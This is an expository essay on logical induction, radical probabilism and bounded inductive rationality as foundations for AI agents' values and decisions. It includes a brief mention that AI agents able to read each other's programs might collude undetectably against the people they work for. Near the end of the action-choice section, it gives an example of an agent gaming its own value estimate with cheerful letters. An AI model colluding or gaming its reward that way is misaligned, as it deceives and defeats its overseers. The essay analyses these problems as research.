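The other construction adds a new constant u to the language, with the single axiom 0 ≤ u ≤ 1. The formula is "x = u". The logic of identity is enough to prove that exactly one number equals u, and the axiom places that number between 0 and 1, so u meets the definition of a LUV.

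The variable u meets the definition so easily because the definition requires only a proof that u has a single value, not any information about what that value is. Chaitin's constant has a value fixed by its definition, even though nobody can work it out. The term "logically uncertain" fits u only loosely, because the axioms are compatible with every value from 0 to 1 and no amount of reasoning would reveal which one u has.

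Without more information about u, the price of "u > 0.6" settles between 0 and 1, like the price of any other open sentence, at a point that depends on how LIA weights its traders. The agent learns about u from sentences that somebody adds to the deductive process's list as feedback. Let A be "my friends are well", and suppose the list now includes "if A then u > 0.6". This rules out every truth assignment in which A is true and "u > 0.6" is false, so the price of "u > 0.6" must eventually be at least the price of A. If A costs 70 cents, the expectation of u can't settle below 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the list also includes "if not A then u < 0.3", the expectation can't settle above 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79. Both limits rise as the agent becomes more confident that its friends are well, reaching 0.54 and 0.93 when A costs 90 cents.

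To compare propositions, the agent can use conditional prices, such as the price of "u > 0.6 and A" divided by the price of A. The expectation of u computed from these prices serves as Jeffrey's desirability of A. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor conditioned on a sentence is a logical inductor for the theory with that sentence added, so these desirabilities also converge and become consistent. They may still be absurd on any particular day. If the prices don't yet reflect that "φ and ψ" implies ψ, "φ and ψ" might be priced at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, which would make φ 1,200 percent likely given ψ. The paper's definition caps the result at 100 percent.

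Feedback such as "if A then u > 0.6" is stronger than what people usually mean, because it covers every case in which A is true. Desirability, by contrast, is an average, so the swimmer could give swimming a desirability of 5 although she gave swimming with cramp −40. Suppose somebody also adds "if B then u < 0.3", where B is "my house burns down". The two sentences together imply that A and B are never both true, so the agent would conclude from two remarks about value that its friends can't be well if its house burns down. If A and B then both happened and the list recorded them, no truth assignment would be consistent with the list, and the exploitability test would be meaningless.

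One repair is to give each remark its own symbol, meaning "this remark is sound", and to write "if remark 17 is sound and A is true, then u > 0.6". The agent can then assign a probability to each remark being sound. If its house burns down while its friends are well, it becomes less confident in one of the remarks instead of denying the facts. This weakens the guarantee, because the lower limit on the expectation of u now depends on how much the agent trusts the remark.

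### Feedback from outside

The theorems about logical inductors assume that the deductive process is a program, but a person who comments on what is good might not follow any program that somebody could write down.

A finite number of remarks causes no difficulty, since a program can contain the list, but the theorems concern an endless run. Garrabrant and colleagues allow an endless series of extra sentences if an efficient program can write it. Conditioning each day's prices on the sentences so far then gives a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. If a program can list a series of sentences, and the series is consistent with the theory, the final prices give positive probability to all of it being true. Without such a program, that probability may shrink to zero, and conditional prices, which divide by it, may become useless.

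Another option is to feed the remarks directly into LIA. The algorithm reads the list only up to the current day, and the proof that its combined trader can't win more than a dollar doesn't seem to depend on where the list comes from. However, the proofs of many other properties use a trader that waits until a sentence appears on the list, and a trader that is an ordinary program can't compute what a person will say next week. The traders would have to read the list as it grows, which looks feasible, but the guarantees would then need new proofs.

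### Is utility still a function?

Demski called this part of his post "Utility Is Not a Function" and wrote that a LUV replaces the idea of a utility function entirely. Read literally, that is too strong. Take any truth assignment W that is complete and consistent with the theory. Garrabrant and colleagues define the value of a LUV X in W as

W(X) = the least upper bound of the numbers q for which W marks "X ≥ q" as true

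Every LUV X is therefore a function that gives a number W(X) to each complete truth assignment W. In the limit, the market's prices form a probability distribution over these assignments, so X behaves exactly like an ordinary random variable, and its expectation is the average of W(X) under that distribution.

The function is computable even by Demski's own test. If a truth assignment is written as an infinite string with one digit for each sentence, a program can find W(u) to within 0.01 by reading only the hundred digits for "u ≥ 0.01", "u ≥ 0.02" and so on up to "u ≥ 1". But no program can generate the string itself, because a complete assignment consistent with arithmetic would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do.

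In the button example, the program would read the single digit for "I press the button at some point". This digit resembles the extra leading digit that Demski rejected because it allowed strings that describe no history. Some truth assignments also describe no history. If the agent never presses the button and the theory can't prove that it never does, some assignments, called non-standard, mark "I press at some point" as true and "I press on day t" as false for every ordinary number t. Two assignments can thus agree about what happens on every day and still differ in utility, so the utility function that returns in the limit is not a function of world-histories.

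Part of Demski's claim still holds. Value no longer depends on a complete physical description of the universe, and nobody has to evaluate a function, because the agent's expectations come from its prices. Those prices need not be coherent until the limit, so on any given day there is no distribution to average over.

The constant construction also supports him, because its function contains no information about what the agent wants. The function only looks up which sentences about u a truth assignment marks as true, so an agent that loves company and an agent that hates it have the same function. They differ in their prices for sentences such as "if I have company, then u > 0.6". Expected-utility theory keeps beliefs in the probabilities and wants in the utility function, but here both are in the prices. In the formula construction, the function describes what the agent wants, as it usually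 does, and the claim that utility is not a function means only that nobody needs to be able to compute it.

### Comparison with expected-utility theory

| Expected-utility theory | With a logically uncertain variable |
|---|---|
| Probabilities obey the laws of probability at every moment | They obey them in the limit, and increasingly respect any relation that an efficient program can list |
| The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations | True in the limit, and nearly true on late days for sums that an efficient program can list |
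| The agent changes its beliefs by conditioning on evidence | It may do so, but any method that passes the test is allowed |
| A utility function gives every complete outcome a number, and in the reductive version a program can compute it | A formula or a constant has exactly one value, which nobody needs to compute |
| The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility | The test contains no rule of choice |

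An example from Garrabrant and colleagues illustrates the first row. Suppose that in an endless series of groups of seven hard sentences, exactly three in each group are true, and nobody can tell which. A logical inductor's prices for each new group will eventually add up to about 3. Individual prices still change as the inductor learns more about the sentences, but a rise in one has to come with a fall in others.

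The last row marks a gap. Garrabrant and colleagues say one drawback of their algorithm is that it doesn't make decisions, even about what to think about next.

### Changing beliefs without Bayes' theorem

When an agent that conditions on evidence learns E, its new probability for any claim H is its old probability for H given E. Following Jeffrey, Demski's August 2020 post *Radical Probabilism* lists three assumptions behind this rule: the agent changes its mind only because of observations, it becomes certain of whatever it observes, and its probabilities conditional on E stay the same when it learns E, a condition called rigidity. Jeffrey rejected all three as general requirements and required only that the agent's probabilities obey the laws of probability at each moment, a view he called radical probabilism.

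A theory built on Dutch books can do without conditioning, even though philosophers have a Dutch book argument for it. Suppose an agent gives E a probability of 50 percent and H a probability of 60 percent given E, but will lower its probability for H to 40 percent when it learns E. A bookie sells the agent a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if E and H are both true and refunds the 60 cents if E is false. If E is true, he buys the ticket back for 40 cents, so the agent loses 20 cents on it. He also sells the agent a 5-cent ticket that pays 10 cents if E is true. In total, the agent loses 15 cents if E is true and 5 cents if it is false.

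The bookie has to know beforehand that the agent will lower its probability to 40 percent. If the agent had raised it to 80 percent instead, the bookie would have had to buy the ticket back for 80 cents. Demski concludes that the argument applies only to agents whose changes of mind are predictable. In his imaginary dialogue between Jeffrey and an orthodox Bayesian, the Bayesian objects that any machine follows some rule, and rules are predictable. Demski answers by appealing to logical uncertainty, since an agent may know every line of its own program and still be unable to say what it will conclude until it has finished thinking.

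An agent can also change its mind without becoming certain of anything. Someone who sees a cloth in dim light might become 80 percent sure that it is red, and be unable to name any proposition of which she is now certain that would justify exactly 80 percent. Jeffrey's rule for such cases, which keeps rigidity, is

new P(H) = P(H given E) × new P(E) + P(H given not E) × new P(not E)

The result can depend on the order of the updates. Suppose A and B each have probability 50 percent and are both true with probability 30 percent. Raising B to 60 percent and then A to 60 percent leaves B at about 61.5 percent. In the opposite order, A ends up at about 61.5 percent and B at 60 percent.

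Jeffrey later preferred to record the strength of the evidence as odds, a method that Demski calls virtual evidence. In Demski's example, a metallurgist's tests favour an earthly origin for an ancient object by 4 to 1, and an anthropologist's study of its style favours an alien origin by 2 to 1. Together they favour an earthly origin by 2 to 1, whichever report arrives first. If the owner's odds on an earthly origin were 3 to 1 before the reports, they become 6 to 1. Virtual evidence would suit feedback about value better than adding sentences to a list, since a remark about what is good rarely deserves certainty. An adviser could say that a friend's recovery favours "u > 0.6" by 4 to 1, and a house fire could then count as evidence against "u > 0.6" without contradicting the adviser's report.

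Philosophers still disagree about how far rigidity holds. Richard Bradley, in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, treats conditioning as appropriate when experience makes the agent certain of a proposition and leaves its conditional beliefs unchanged. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues for a non-rigid rule in cases where learning E also changes one's view of how E came to be true. He is writing about belief, but his point also matters for desirability. Suppose the swimmer's family hears from a worried-sounding caller that she went for a swim. They become certain that she swam, and at the same time think it more likely that if she swam, she had a cramp. The news that she swam is now less welcome than its earlier desirability implied.

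Even if an agent gives up Bayes' theorem as a universal rule, its beliefs must eventually settle down, and conditioning alone does not ensure this. For example, a Bayesian might be sure that a coin lands heads either a third or two thirds of the time, when the coin is in fact fair. Each toss doubles the odds of one hypothesis against the other. The evidence returns to balance infinitely often, and each time the next toss moves the probabilities from 50–50 to two thirds and one third, so they never converge. Somebody who considered only two theories of what is good, both wrong, could swing between them in the same way. A logical inductor's expectation of u can't keep swinging like this, because a trader would profit from every swing.

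As in the button example, today's estimate must also match what the agent expects its later estimate to be. Suppose the agent now estimates u at 0.5 but expects its estimate after a month of thought to be 0.7 on average. It then gives different prices to a contract that pays the value of u and a contract that pays next month's estimate of u, even though the two will be worth the same next month. A bookie can sell the agent the more expensive contract and buy the cheaper one from it.

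This applies only to changes that the agent expects its own reasoning to produce. Demski imagines a pill that would rearrange a person's beliefs at random. She has no reason to adopt those beliefs now, because she trusts her reasoning, not everything that might change her mind. He thinks the same is true of values, which he ties to "your trust in the ongoing process of reasoning" rather than to a function. The idea is attractive, but he admits that people can't say exactly which changes continue their reasoning and which disrupt it. The exploitability test wouldn't help an agent decide, for example, whether a year in a monastery would continue its reasoning or disrupt it.

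### Why dollars?

The test counts winnings in dollars, so it is open to the old objection that losing money hurts only an agent that already values money. Here the agent would also have to value the millionth dollar as much as the first.

Settling the bets in utility itself would not help. Exploitation requires unlimited winnings, but u never exceeds 1, so no series of bets could yield unlimited utility, and every agent would count as unexploitable.

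It works better to treat the dollars as units of account. An agent that prices a sentence at 40 cents and its double negation at 50 has two different estimates for the same claim. A trader's winnings measure how large such mistakes are and how long they last, whether or not the agent cares about money or anybody ever pays. This interpretation seems acceptable for beliefs, and so for estimates of u, which are made of the same kind of prices. But it makes the conclusion weaker. An exploitable agent has overlooked a pattern that it could have used to estimate u, though it will not necessarily end up with less of what it values, because that depends on how it turns its estimates into actions.

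### Consistency without content

Replacing u with 1 − u throughout turns the remark "if A then u > 0.6" into "if A then u < 0.4" and gives every trading strategy a mirror image. If no efficient trader could exploit the old prices, none can exploit the new ones, so the agent still passes the test even though its preferences are reversed.

Expected-utility theory does not resolve this either, since it allows any utility function. Many philosophers think that a theory of rationality should address how people should pursue their ends, not which ends they should have, and on that view the symmetry is not a defect.

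The two theories still differ in that a specified utility function gives every outcome a value, while feedback about u leaves gaps. In those gaps, the agent's expectations depend on arbitrary facts about the order and weights of the traders. More feedback helps if it follows a pattern, because an efficient trader could exploit an agent that never learned the pattern. Where there is no feedback, agents are under no such pressure to agree. "Radical Probabilism" accepts that two people can each be perfectly rational by its standards and never trust each other's conclusions, however long the other has thought, except where good feedback is available. Similarly, two unexploitable agents could hear the same remarks about u and disagree forever about the cases that the remarks don't cover.

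The objection is correct, but it is a problem only for someone who hoped to derive values from consistency. Demski's proposal concerns how an agent can hold and revise values that come from elsewhere, so most of the practical difficulty is in choosing the feedback.

### When concepts change

Valuing propositions was supposed to let an agent keep its values when its understanding of physics changed, but the reviewer thought Jeffrey's theory was only a hint of a solution. A full solution would specify the language of the propositions, explain how observations change their desirability, and prove something useful about the resulting agent. The reviewer did not think Demski had shown that logical induction could do this.

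The constant construction supplies the first two items, since its language is that of the theory and desirabilities change with the market's prices. The language can reserve unused symbols for new concepts, and sentences that connect new concepts to old ones get prices like any others. Suppose the agent has learned that u is high if its friends are well, and later comes to think of people as patterns of activity that a machine could copy. The sentence "a copy of a friend is a friend" now affects its expectation of u. If the sentence's price is 90 cents, most of the agent's concern for its friends carries over to their copies.

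Nothing guarantees that it carries over well. There may be no observation or proof that bears on whether a copy is a friend, and the test then permits almost any price between $0 and $1. An agent could remain unexploitable even if it connected its new concepts to its old ones so badly that hardly anything it once cared about still counted. The third item on the reviewer's list is therefore missing where it is needed.

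The reviewer's alternative, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps a utility function over familiar things. The reviewer acknowledges that it has drawbacks, chiefly a condition called the monotonicity principle. This approach is most convincing when the original concept was clear enough to settle new cases. If the agent's idea of a friend never determined whether a copy would count as one, the agent's designer has to decide that in advance. Demski's agent can leave the question open and keep thinking about it, though it can't use the exploitability test to check whether its answer is right.

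## Choosing actions from the expectations

An agent with unexploitable expectations of u still needs a way to choose between actions, which the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues doesn't provide. Jeffrey's theory suggests a natural rule. Each day, the agent compares the expectations of u conditional on each available action, and takes the action with the highest. Conditional prices give these expectations, just as they gave desirabilities.

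Philosophers call this rule evidential decision theory. Broome objects to it that an act can be welcome news without doing any good. With a logical inductor, the rule can go wrong even when the act that would be the most welcome news is also the one that would do the most good.

### The action that nobody tests

Suppose an agent must output 5 or 10 each day, and u is a tenth of its output. Choosing 5 gives u = 0.5 and choosing 10 gives u = 1, so the agent should choose 10.

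Now suppose the price of "I choose 10" is 0.001. Consider also a contract that pays u dollars if the agent chooses 10 and nothing otherwise. It should cost 0.001 too, because u is 1 whenever the agent chooses 10, but suppose the market prices it at 0.0003. The expectation of u conditional on choosing 10 is then

0.0003 / 0.001 = 0.3

If the market correctly gives choosing 5 a conditional expectation of 0.5, the agent chooses 5.

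A trader who notices the error can place a conditional bet. He pays 30 cents and receives u dollars if the agent chooses 10, or his 30 cents back if it doesn't. He would make 70 cents if the agent chose 10, but the agent chooses 5 every day, so he always gets his money back. Traders therefore neither profit from correcting the price nor lose money by keeping it wrong.

The trader can profit from another trade, in which he sells a share of "I choose 10" for 0.1 cents and buys the contract for 0.03 cents. The two always pay the same amount, so he keeps 0.07 cents. If the prices never changed, he could do this every day and exploit the market. But the agent never chooses 10, so both prices fall towards zero. If they halve every day, his profits over all time add up to 0.14 cents, and the ratio between the prices can stay at 0.3 forever.

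Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, showed in 2017 that some logical inductors do behave like this. In his example, one trader starts with most of the money and bets every day that u will be about 0.5 if the agent chooses 5 and about 0 if it chooses 10. The agent therefore chooses 5, so the first bet is accurate and the second never takes effect. The trader loses nothing and can repeat the bets the next day. Other logical inductors lead the agent to choose 10. Both kinds pass the exploitability test, so the choice depends on the order and weights of the traders.

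One could repair this example by requiring each day's prices to be consistent with everything the deductive process has listed so far. Once the list includes "if I choose 10, then u = 1", the contract must have the same price as the share, so the ratio is 1. This works only when the theory can prove what each action is worth, and an agent that wonders whether moving abroad would be good for its friends has no such proof.

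One can also read the agent's behaviour as a preference for 5. That reading is wrong if utility is a formula, because the formula gives 10 a higher value. But if u is an undefined constant, and the agent gets feedback only about what actually happens, it is hard to see what would distinguish a mistaken estimate of an untried action from a real dislike of it.

### Exploring on purpose

The usual remedy is to make the agent try every action occasionally. Suppose it chooses 10 whenever the price of "I choose 10" is below 1 cent, chooses 5 whenever the price of "I choose 5" is below 1 cent, and otherwise follows the conditional expectations. If the market became sure that the agent would choose 5, the price of "I choose 10" would fall below 1 cent and the agent would choose 10. As in the example of the friend who owns a brain scanner, the price stays so close to 1 cent that traders can't tell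 which days the agent will explore.

The agent therefore chooses 10 on about one day in a hundred, and the conditional bets take effect on those days. A trader who pays 30 cents gains 70 cents each time, so his winnings would grow without limit if the price didn't rise. The conditional expectation has to approach 1, and from then on the agent chooses 10 on all but about 1 percent of days.

In this example, exploration reduces the agent's utility by only half of 1 percent. The loss would be far larger if one of the actions were fatal. An agent that tries such an action on 1 percent of days has about a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred days.

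Garrabrant pointed out a less obvious cost, which is that an action the agent takes to explore can have different consequences from the same action taken deliberately. In particular, other people may be able to predict only the deliberate one. He changed the example so that the agent gains a little by choosing 10 but much more if the market expects it to choose 5:

u = (number chosen + 100 × price of "I choose 5") / 1000

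This resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards a person in advance if it expects her to turn down a small extra prize. If the agent nearly always chooses 5, the price of "I choose 5" is about 99 cents and u is 0.104. When the agent explores by choosing 10, the price is still 99 cents because the market didn't predict the exploration, and u is 0.109. The agent concludes that 10 is better and starts choosing it regularly. As the market adjusts, the price of "I choose 5" falls to 1 cent and u falls to 0.011.

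Choosing 10 still looks better by 0.005 every time, because the exploring agent finds the same price whichever number it picks. Some philosophers would defend the choice, since the price is already fixed when the agent acts. But the agent ends up with about a tenth of what it had before it began to learn from its experiments.

The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the agent's opponent tries to predict the agent's move and copy it. The opponent can't foresee the agent's exploratory defections and goes on cooperating, so the agent does better when it explores by defecting. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to predict this and defects too, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

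### Secrets the agent can't forget

Garrabrant's other obstacle appears when the agent knows something that a predictor doesn't. Suppose the agent can see a bit b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The predictor can't see b but knows how the agent would behave in either case. When b is 0, u is the number chosen divided by 1000. When b is 1, the agent receives an extra 0.1 if the predictor predicts that the agent would have chosen 5 had b been 0.

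An agent that always chooses 10 gets 0.010 every time. An agent that chooses 5 when b is 0 and 10 when b is 1 gets 0.005 in half the cases and 0.110 in the other half, for an average of 0.0575. Before seeing the bit, any agent would prefer to follow the second policy. But once it sees that b is 0, choosing 5 gets it 0.005 less than choosing 10. If it sees that b is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done in the other case. An agent that follows the conditional expectations therefore learns to choose 10 in both cases.

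Garrabrant compares this to poker, where a player with a good hand profits from the way she would have played a bad one. People also sometimes accept a small disadvantage to behave the same whether or not they know a secret, so that nobody can tell they know it.

Updateless decision theory is a known solution to this problem for ordinary uncertainty. The agent goes back to its prior and uses it to choose a complete plan for both cases. A logical inductor has no suitable prior, because its early prices may be nonsense and aren't a coherent set of probabilities that already specifies how to respond to every later calculation. Garrabrant regarded this as a serious defect even in theory, because an agent that can foresee its own behaviour would want to replace how it makes decisions.

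### Reasoning from false premises

These difficulties are related to a question that Garrabrant and colleagues left open in 2016. In 1993, a mathematician who was asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false might have said that certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. The theorem was proved in 1994, so classical logic now also allows the answer that 1 = 2, because everything follows from a contradiction. The mathematician's answer still seems much more useful, and mathematicians often reason from assumptions that turn out to be impossible.

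Whenever an agent that runs a fixed program chooses among, say, three actions, it may imagine a future for each, but its program will produce only one of those futures, and the other two contradict facts about the program. The agent needs sensible answers about what would happen if it took an action that its program logically rules out.

Until the deductive process rules out a false premise, market prices have to reflect the possibility that it is true. If the proof takes a long time to appear, a logical inductor's prices conditional on the premise are therefore probably reasonable in the meantime, but Garrabrant and colleagues couldn't prove this. The final price of a refuted premise is zero, and their theorems don't constrain prices conditional on it. Those prices stay bad for the agent that never chooses 10.

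The forum post *training garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* proposes training directly for the missing ability. Each agent in a series looks at what earlier agents did and what the traders predicted for each action those agents could have taken. The method rewards traders for correctly predicting what would have happened, and the current agent uses their predictions to evaluate its own options. Any method of this kind needs a way to score predictions about actions that no agent took, which the agents' choices don't provide.

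### Judging choices by their results

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids the question of what other actions would have led to. It applies a test like exploitability directly to an agent's choices and its estimates of what those choices will bring.

In each round the agent faces a finite set of options. It picks one, states an estimate of the reward it will receive, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent didn't pick. Later options may depend on earlier choices, but the agent tries only to get a high reward in the current round.

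The agent learns from a list of hypotheses, which are programs that do the same two things. A hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The list might contain every program that runs within a certain time limit. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- No overestimation: in the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
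- Coverage: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have evidence against it. It gets this evidence from test rounds, in which it chooses what the hypothesis recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of (reward − promise) over these tests, and in the rounds where the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate, this record must fall without limit.

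The agent that always chose 5 meets the first condition if it estimates 0.5, because it receives 0.5, but it violates the second. The hypothesis "choose 10, and expect 1" predicts a higher reward than the agent's estimate in every round, so the agent has to test it. Every test yields exactly 1, so the record stays at zero and the agent never has a reason to reject the hypothesis. From some round onwards, therefore, the agent's estimate must be at least 1. To avoid overestimating, it must then receive an average of 1, which it can do only by choosing 10 in almost every round.

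The theory also handles rewards that the agent can't calculate. Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a fixed payment or the binary digit of pi at position 2<sup>t</sup>, which is 0 or 1. If no feasible method predicts these digits, a hypothesis that always recommends the digit and promises 0.49 gains about 0.01 per test on average. Its record rises, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument works for any promise below ½. Another hypothesis recommends the fixed payment and promises exactly that amount, so the reward always matches its promise. The agent must therefore average at least the larger of ½ and the fixed payment. To do this, it has to learn to take the digit when the payment is below ½ and the payment when it is above ½.

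A third example is a paradox for logically omniscient agents. One option pays ½. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew it would choose the first option would know that the second was worth 1, and would choose that instead, contradicting what it knew. The theory of Oesterheld and colleagues avoids the contradiction because the agent doesn't need to estimate the value of the option it doesn't take. The second option pays 0 every time the agent tries it, while the first always pays the expected ½, so the agent settles on the first.

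### An auction between hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis starts with zero wealth and bids either the reward it promises or all its wealth, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. After each round n, every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, such as 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i.

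Suppose hypothesis 1 recommends 5 and promises 0.5, hypothesis 2 recommends 10 and promises 1, and hypothesis 1 wins the opening tie:

| Round | Bid for 5 | Bid for 10 | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.458 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.521 | 10 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |

In round 5, hypothesis 2 pays 0.521 and receives 1. It can then afford to bid the full amount it promises, and the agent chooses 10 from then on.

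A hypothesis that makes false promises soon runs out of money. Suppose the best option pays 0.5, and hypothesis 3 promises 1 for an option that pays nothing. It wins only when it has saved more than 0.5, and then it loses all its savings. With the allowance above, this happens at about rounds 50, 4,600 and 420,000. Each hypothesis's total allowance is infinite, so the tests never stop, but they become extremely rare.

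The total allowance also limits how much the agent can overestimate its rewards. Its estimates can exceed its rewards only by using up allowances, so over the first thousand rounds it can overestimate by at most about 0.012 per round on average.

This agent is far faster than the logical induction algorithm, because the auction only has to find the highest bid in a finite list. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses it considers. It normally does need that extra time, because otherwise one of the hypotheses could simulate the agent, recommend an option the agent was not going to choose, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, so it would violate the coverage condition.

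### What the agent is sure to earn

If the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees some reward, its average reward eventually reaches at least that level. The proof extends the argument about choosing 10 to any guaranteed amount. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the result as protection against schemes for extracting money. Nobody can keep taking money from the agent through a series of trades that it could decline, because on average it ends up with at least as much as declining would guarantee.

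The guarantee extends to lotteries. If an option's rewards are independent random draws, and an efficient program can compute their averages, the agent's average reward will almost surely be at least as high as that option's. The same holds for non-random rewards that no feasible method can predict better than chance. The agent therefore learns to maximise expected reward wherever such a program can compute the expectations. It doesn't start from a probability distribution or a utility function, though someone still has to supply the rewards.

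The promises are essential because simply trying out different policies and keeping the one that earned most can make a worse policy look better. Suppose the agent is offered payments of 0.2 and 0.4 in odd rounds, and 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds. One policy always takes the larger payment. Another takes the smallest payment above ½, or the larger payment if neither is above ½. If the agent tests the first policy in odd rounds and the second in even rounds, the first earns 0.4 per round and the second earns 0.6, even though the first is better. With promises, the first policy can commit to 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even rounds. It keeps its promise in every test, so the agent has no reason to reject it.

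Random tests would also prevent this kind of bias, and many theories of learning rely on them. In these theories, an agent should minimise regret, the difference between what it earned and what a better policy would have earned. Oesterheld and colleagues object that minimising regret can require an agent to earn less than it could. In their example, the agent chooses the first of two options with probability p. That option pays ¼ + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more. The agent earns the most, ¾, if it always chooses the first option. The second option would then have paid 1, so the agent's regret is ¼. If it always chooses the second option, it has no regret but earns only ¼.

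They also dislike making rationality depend on a source of randomness that the environment can't predict. They concede that an artificial agent can nearly always find one in practice, so their objection is mostly one of principle.

### Two agents in a game

Surprisingly, two of these agents can cooperate when they play a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Suppose both players get 0.7 if they cooperate and 0.3 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player can guarantee itself 0.3 by defecting, and the theorem about guaranteed rewards shows that neither will average less than that. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some pairs of agents cooperate in nearly every round. More generally, any pattern of play that gives both players more than they could guarantee by sticking to a single move is possible, at least approximately.

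The proof constructs such a pair. Both agents estimate, say, 0.6 in every round and usually cooperate. In rare rounds, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 0.6, and the other defects. Testing the hypothesis "defect, and expect 1" then yields only 0.3, so its record drops by 0.7 with every test. The first agent has enough evidence to reject the hypothesis, although defecting in a normal round would have yielded the promised 1.

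Cooperation in this proof depends on unrepresentative tests. The coverage condition requires the agent to test a hypothesis repeatedly, but it doesn't require the test rounds to be typical. This weakness can sustain cooperation between two agents, but it could equally sustain an outcome only slightly better than mutual defection. The theorem shows that cooperation is compatible with this kind of rationality, but not that two separately built agents would achieve it. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the frequencies of play approach the equilibria of ordinary game theory.

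*Math for AI safety* discusses a different way for agents to cooperate, in which each can read the other's program. An agent called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. With logical induction, it could instead use the price of the sentence "my opponent cooperates", which changes as the agent thinks. It would still need a way to choose its action based on that price. The paper also warns that AI agents that can read each other's programs might collude against the people they work for, and that those people might not be able to detect it.

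### Comparing the approaches

| | Logical inductor, conditional expectations | The same with exploration | Boundedly rational inductive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action with a provably good reward | The agent may never take it | In the choice between 5 and 10, it takes the better one on all but a small share of days | Its average reward reaches at least the guaranteed amount |
| Tests of other actions | None | A fixed share of days, forever | Endless, but they can become ever rarer |
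| Beliefs about other questions | Coherent in the limit | Coherent in the limit | No constraint |
| Feedback needed | Sentences added to a list | Sentences added to a list | A numerical reward after every choice |

The theory of Oesterheld and colleagues gives the strongest guarantee about choices, but it doesn't make testing safe. It is easy to write a program that recommends drinking poison and predicts a reward of 1, so an agent whose estimates stay below 1 has to keep testing the poison. The proofs assume that the agent survives every test, and making the tests rarer only postpones the problem.

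The theory also doesn't remove both of Garrabrant's obstacles. Its agents learn to turn down the small prize in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is always right, because this guarantees the large reward. But in Garrabrant's version, the predictor knows no more than the agent. If it expects 10 and the agent tests 5, the agent gets almost nothing, so the theorem doesn't apply. In the hidden-bit problem, the agent tries to maximise only the current round's reward, so it has no obvious reason to choose 5 when b is 0.

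The two theories might be combined. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that an agent meeting their conditions could be built from a logical inductor with some randomness added. They also ask whether modifying these conditions could make the agent's estimates coherent. Under the current conditions, an agent may estimate its own rewards well without having sensible beliefs about anything else.

The last row of the table describes the main difficulty for an agent that has a logically uncertain variable u in place of a utility function. The auction has to give the winning hypothesis a reward after every round, but nobody ever observes the value of u. The reward could instead be the agent's next estimate of u, but then the winning hypotheses would be those that raise the estimate. An agent that cares about a daughter abroad might learn to arrange for cheerful letters from her, whether or not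 she is well.

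## Values that no proof settles

An agent may know exactly what its utility depends on and still have no way to find out what that utility is. Suppose the utility u is 1 if the agent presses a button on some day and 0 if it never does. Pressing the button would establish that u is 1. But if the agent keeps waiting, no day of waiting shows that it will wait forever, and its theory may be unable to prove that it will. The example comes from an older puzzle about self-trust, and Demski meant his proposal to handle cases of this kind.

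### The procrastination paradox

The puzzle arose in research on machines that rewrite their own programs and so have to decide whether to trust their successors. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that takes a default action unless it finds a proof that another action is at least as good.

Suppose the default is to press the button now, and the alternative is to wait and face the same choice tomorrow with the same program. The agent doesn't care when the button is pressed. It reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. The button is pressed either way, so waiting is at least as good as pressing now, and the agent waits. It repeats this argument every day and never presses the button.

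The agent's mistake is to trust tomorrow's proof by adopting the axiom "if my theory proves φ, then φ is true" for every sentence φ. When φ is 0 = 1, this axiom is equivalent to the claim that the theory is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory that includes arithmetic and proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so it proves every sentence, including the one that says waiting is fine.

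Without the axiom, as in standard set theory (ZFC), the agent can't justify waiting and presses the button. That is the right result here, but the same lack of trust prevents the agent from approving harmless changes to its own program. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. Fallenstein and Soares warn that removing the obstacle can easily bring the paradox back.

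One attempted fix gives each day's agent a different theory, which proves that whatever the next day's theory proves is true. In December 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox*, a workshop report announced by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. It shows that if every theory in an endless chain of this kind extends Peano arithmetic, the theories can hold only in structures that contain extra numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Yudkowsky called this the Procrastination Theorem.

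The theories in an earlier chain by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were consistent but proved some false statements. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* constructs a chain of theories that are sound, meaning they prove only true statements. Each theory proves the next one consistent but does not prove it sound.

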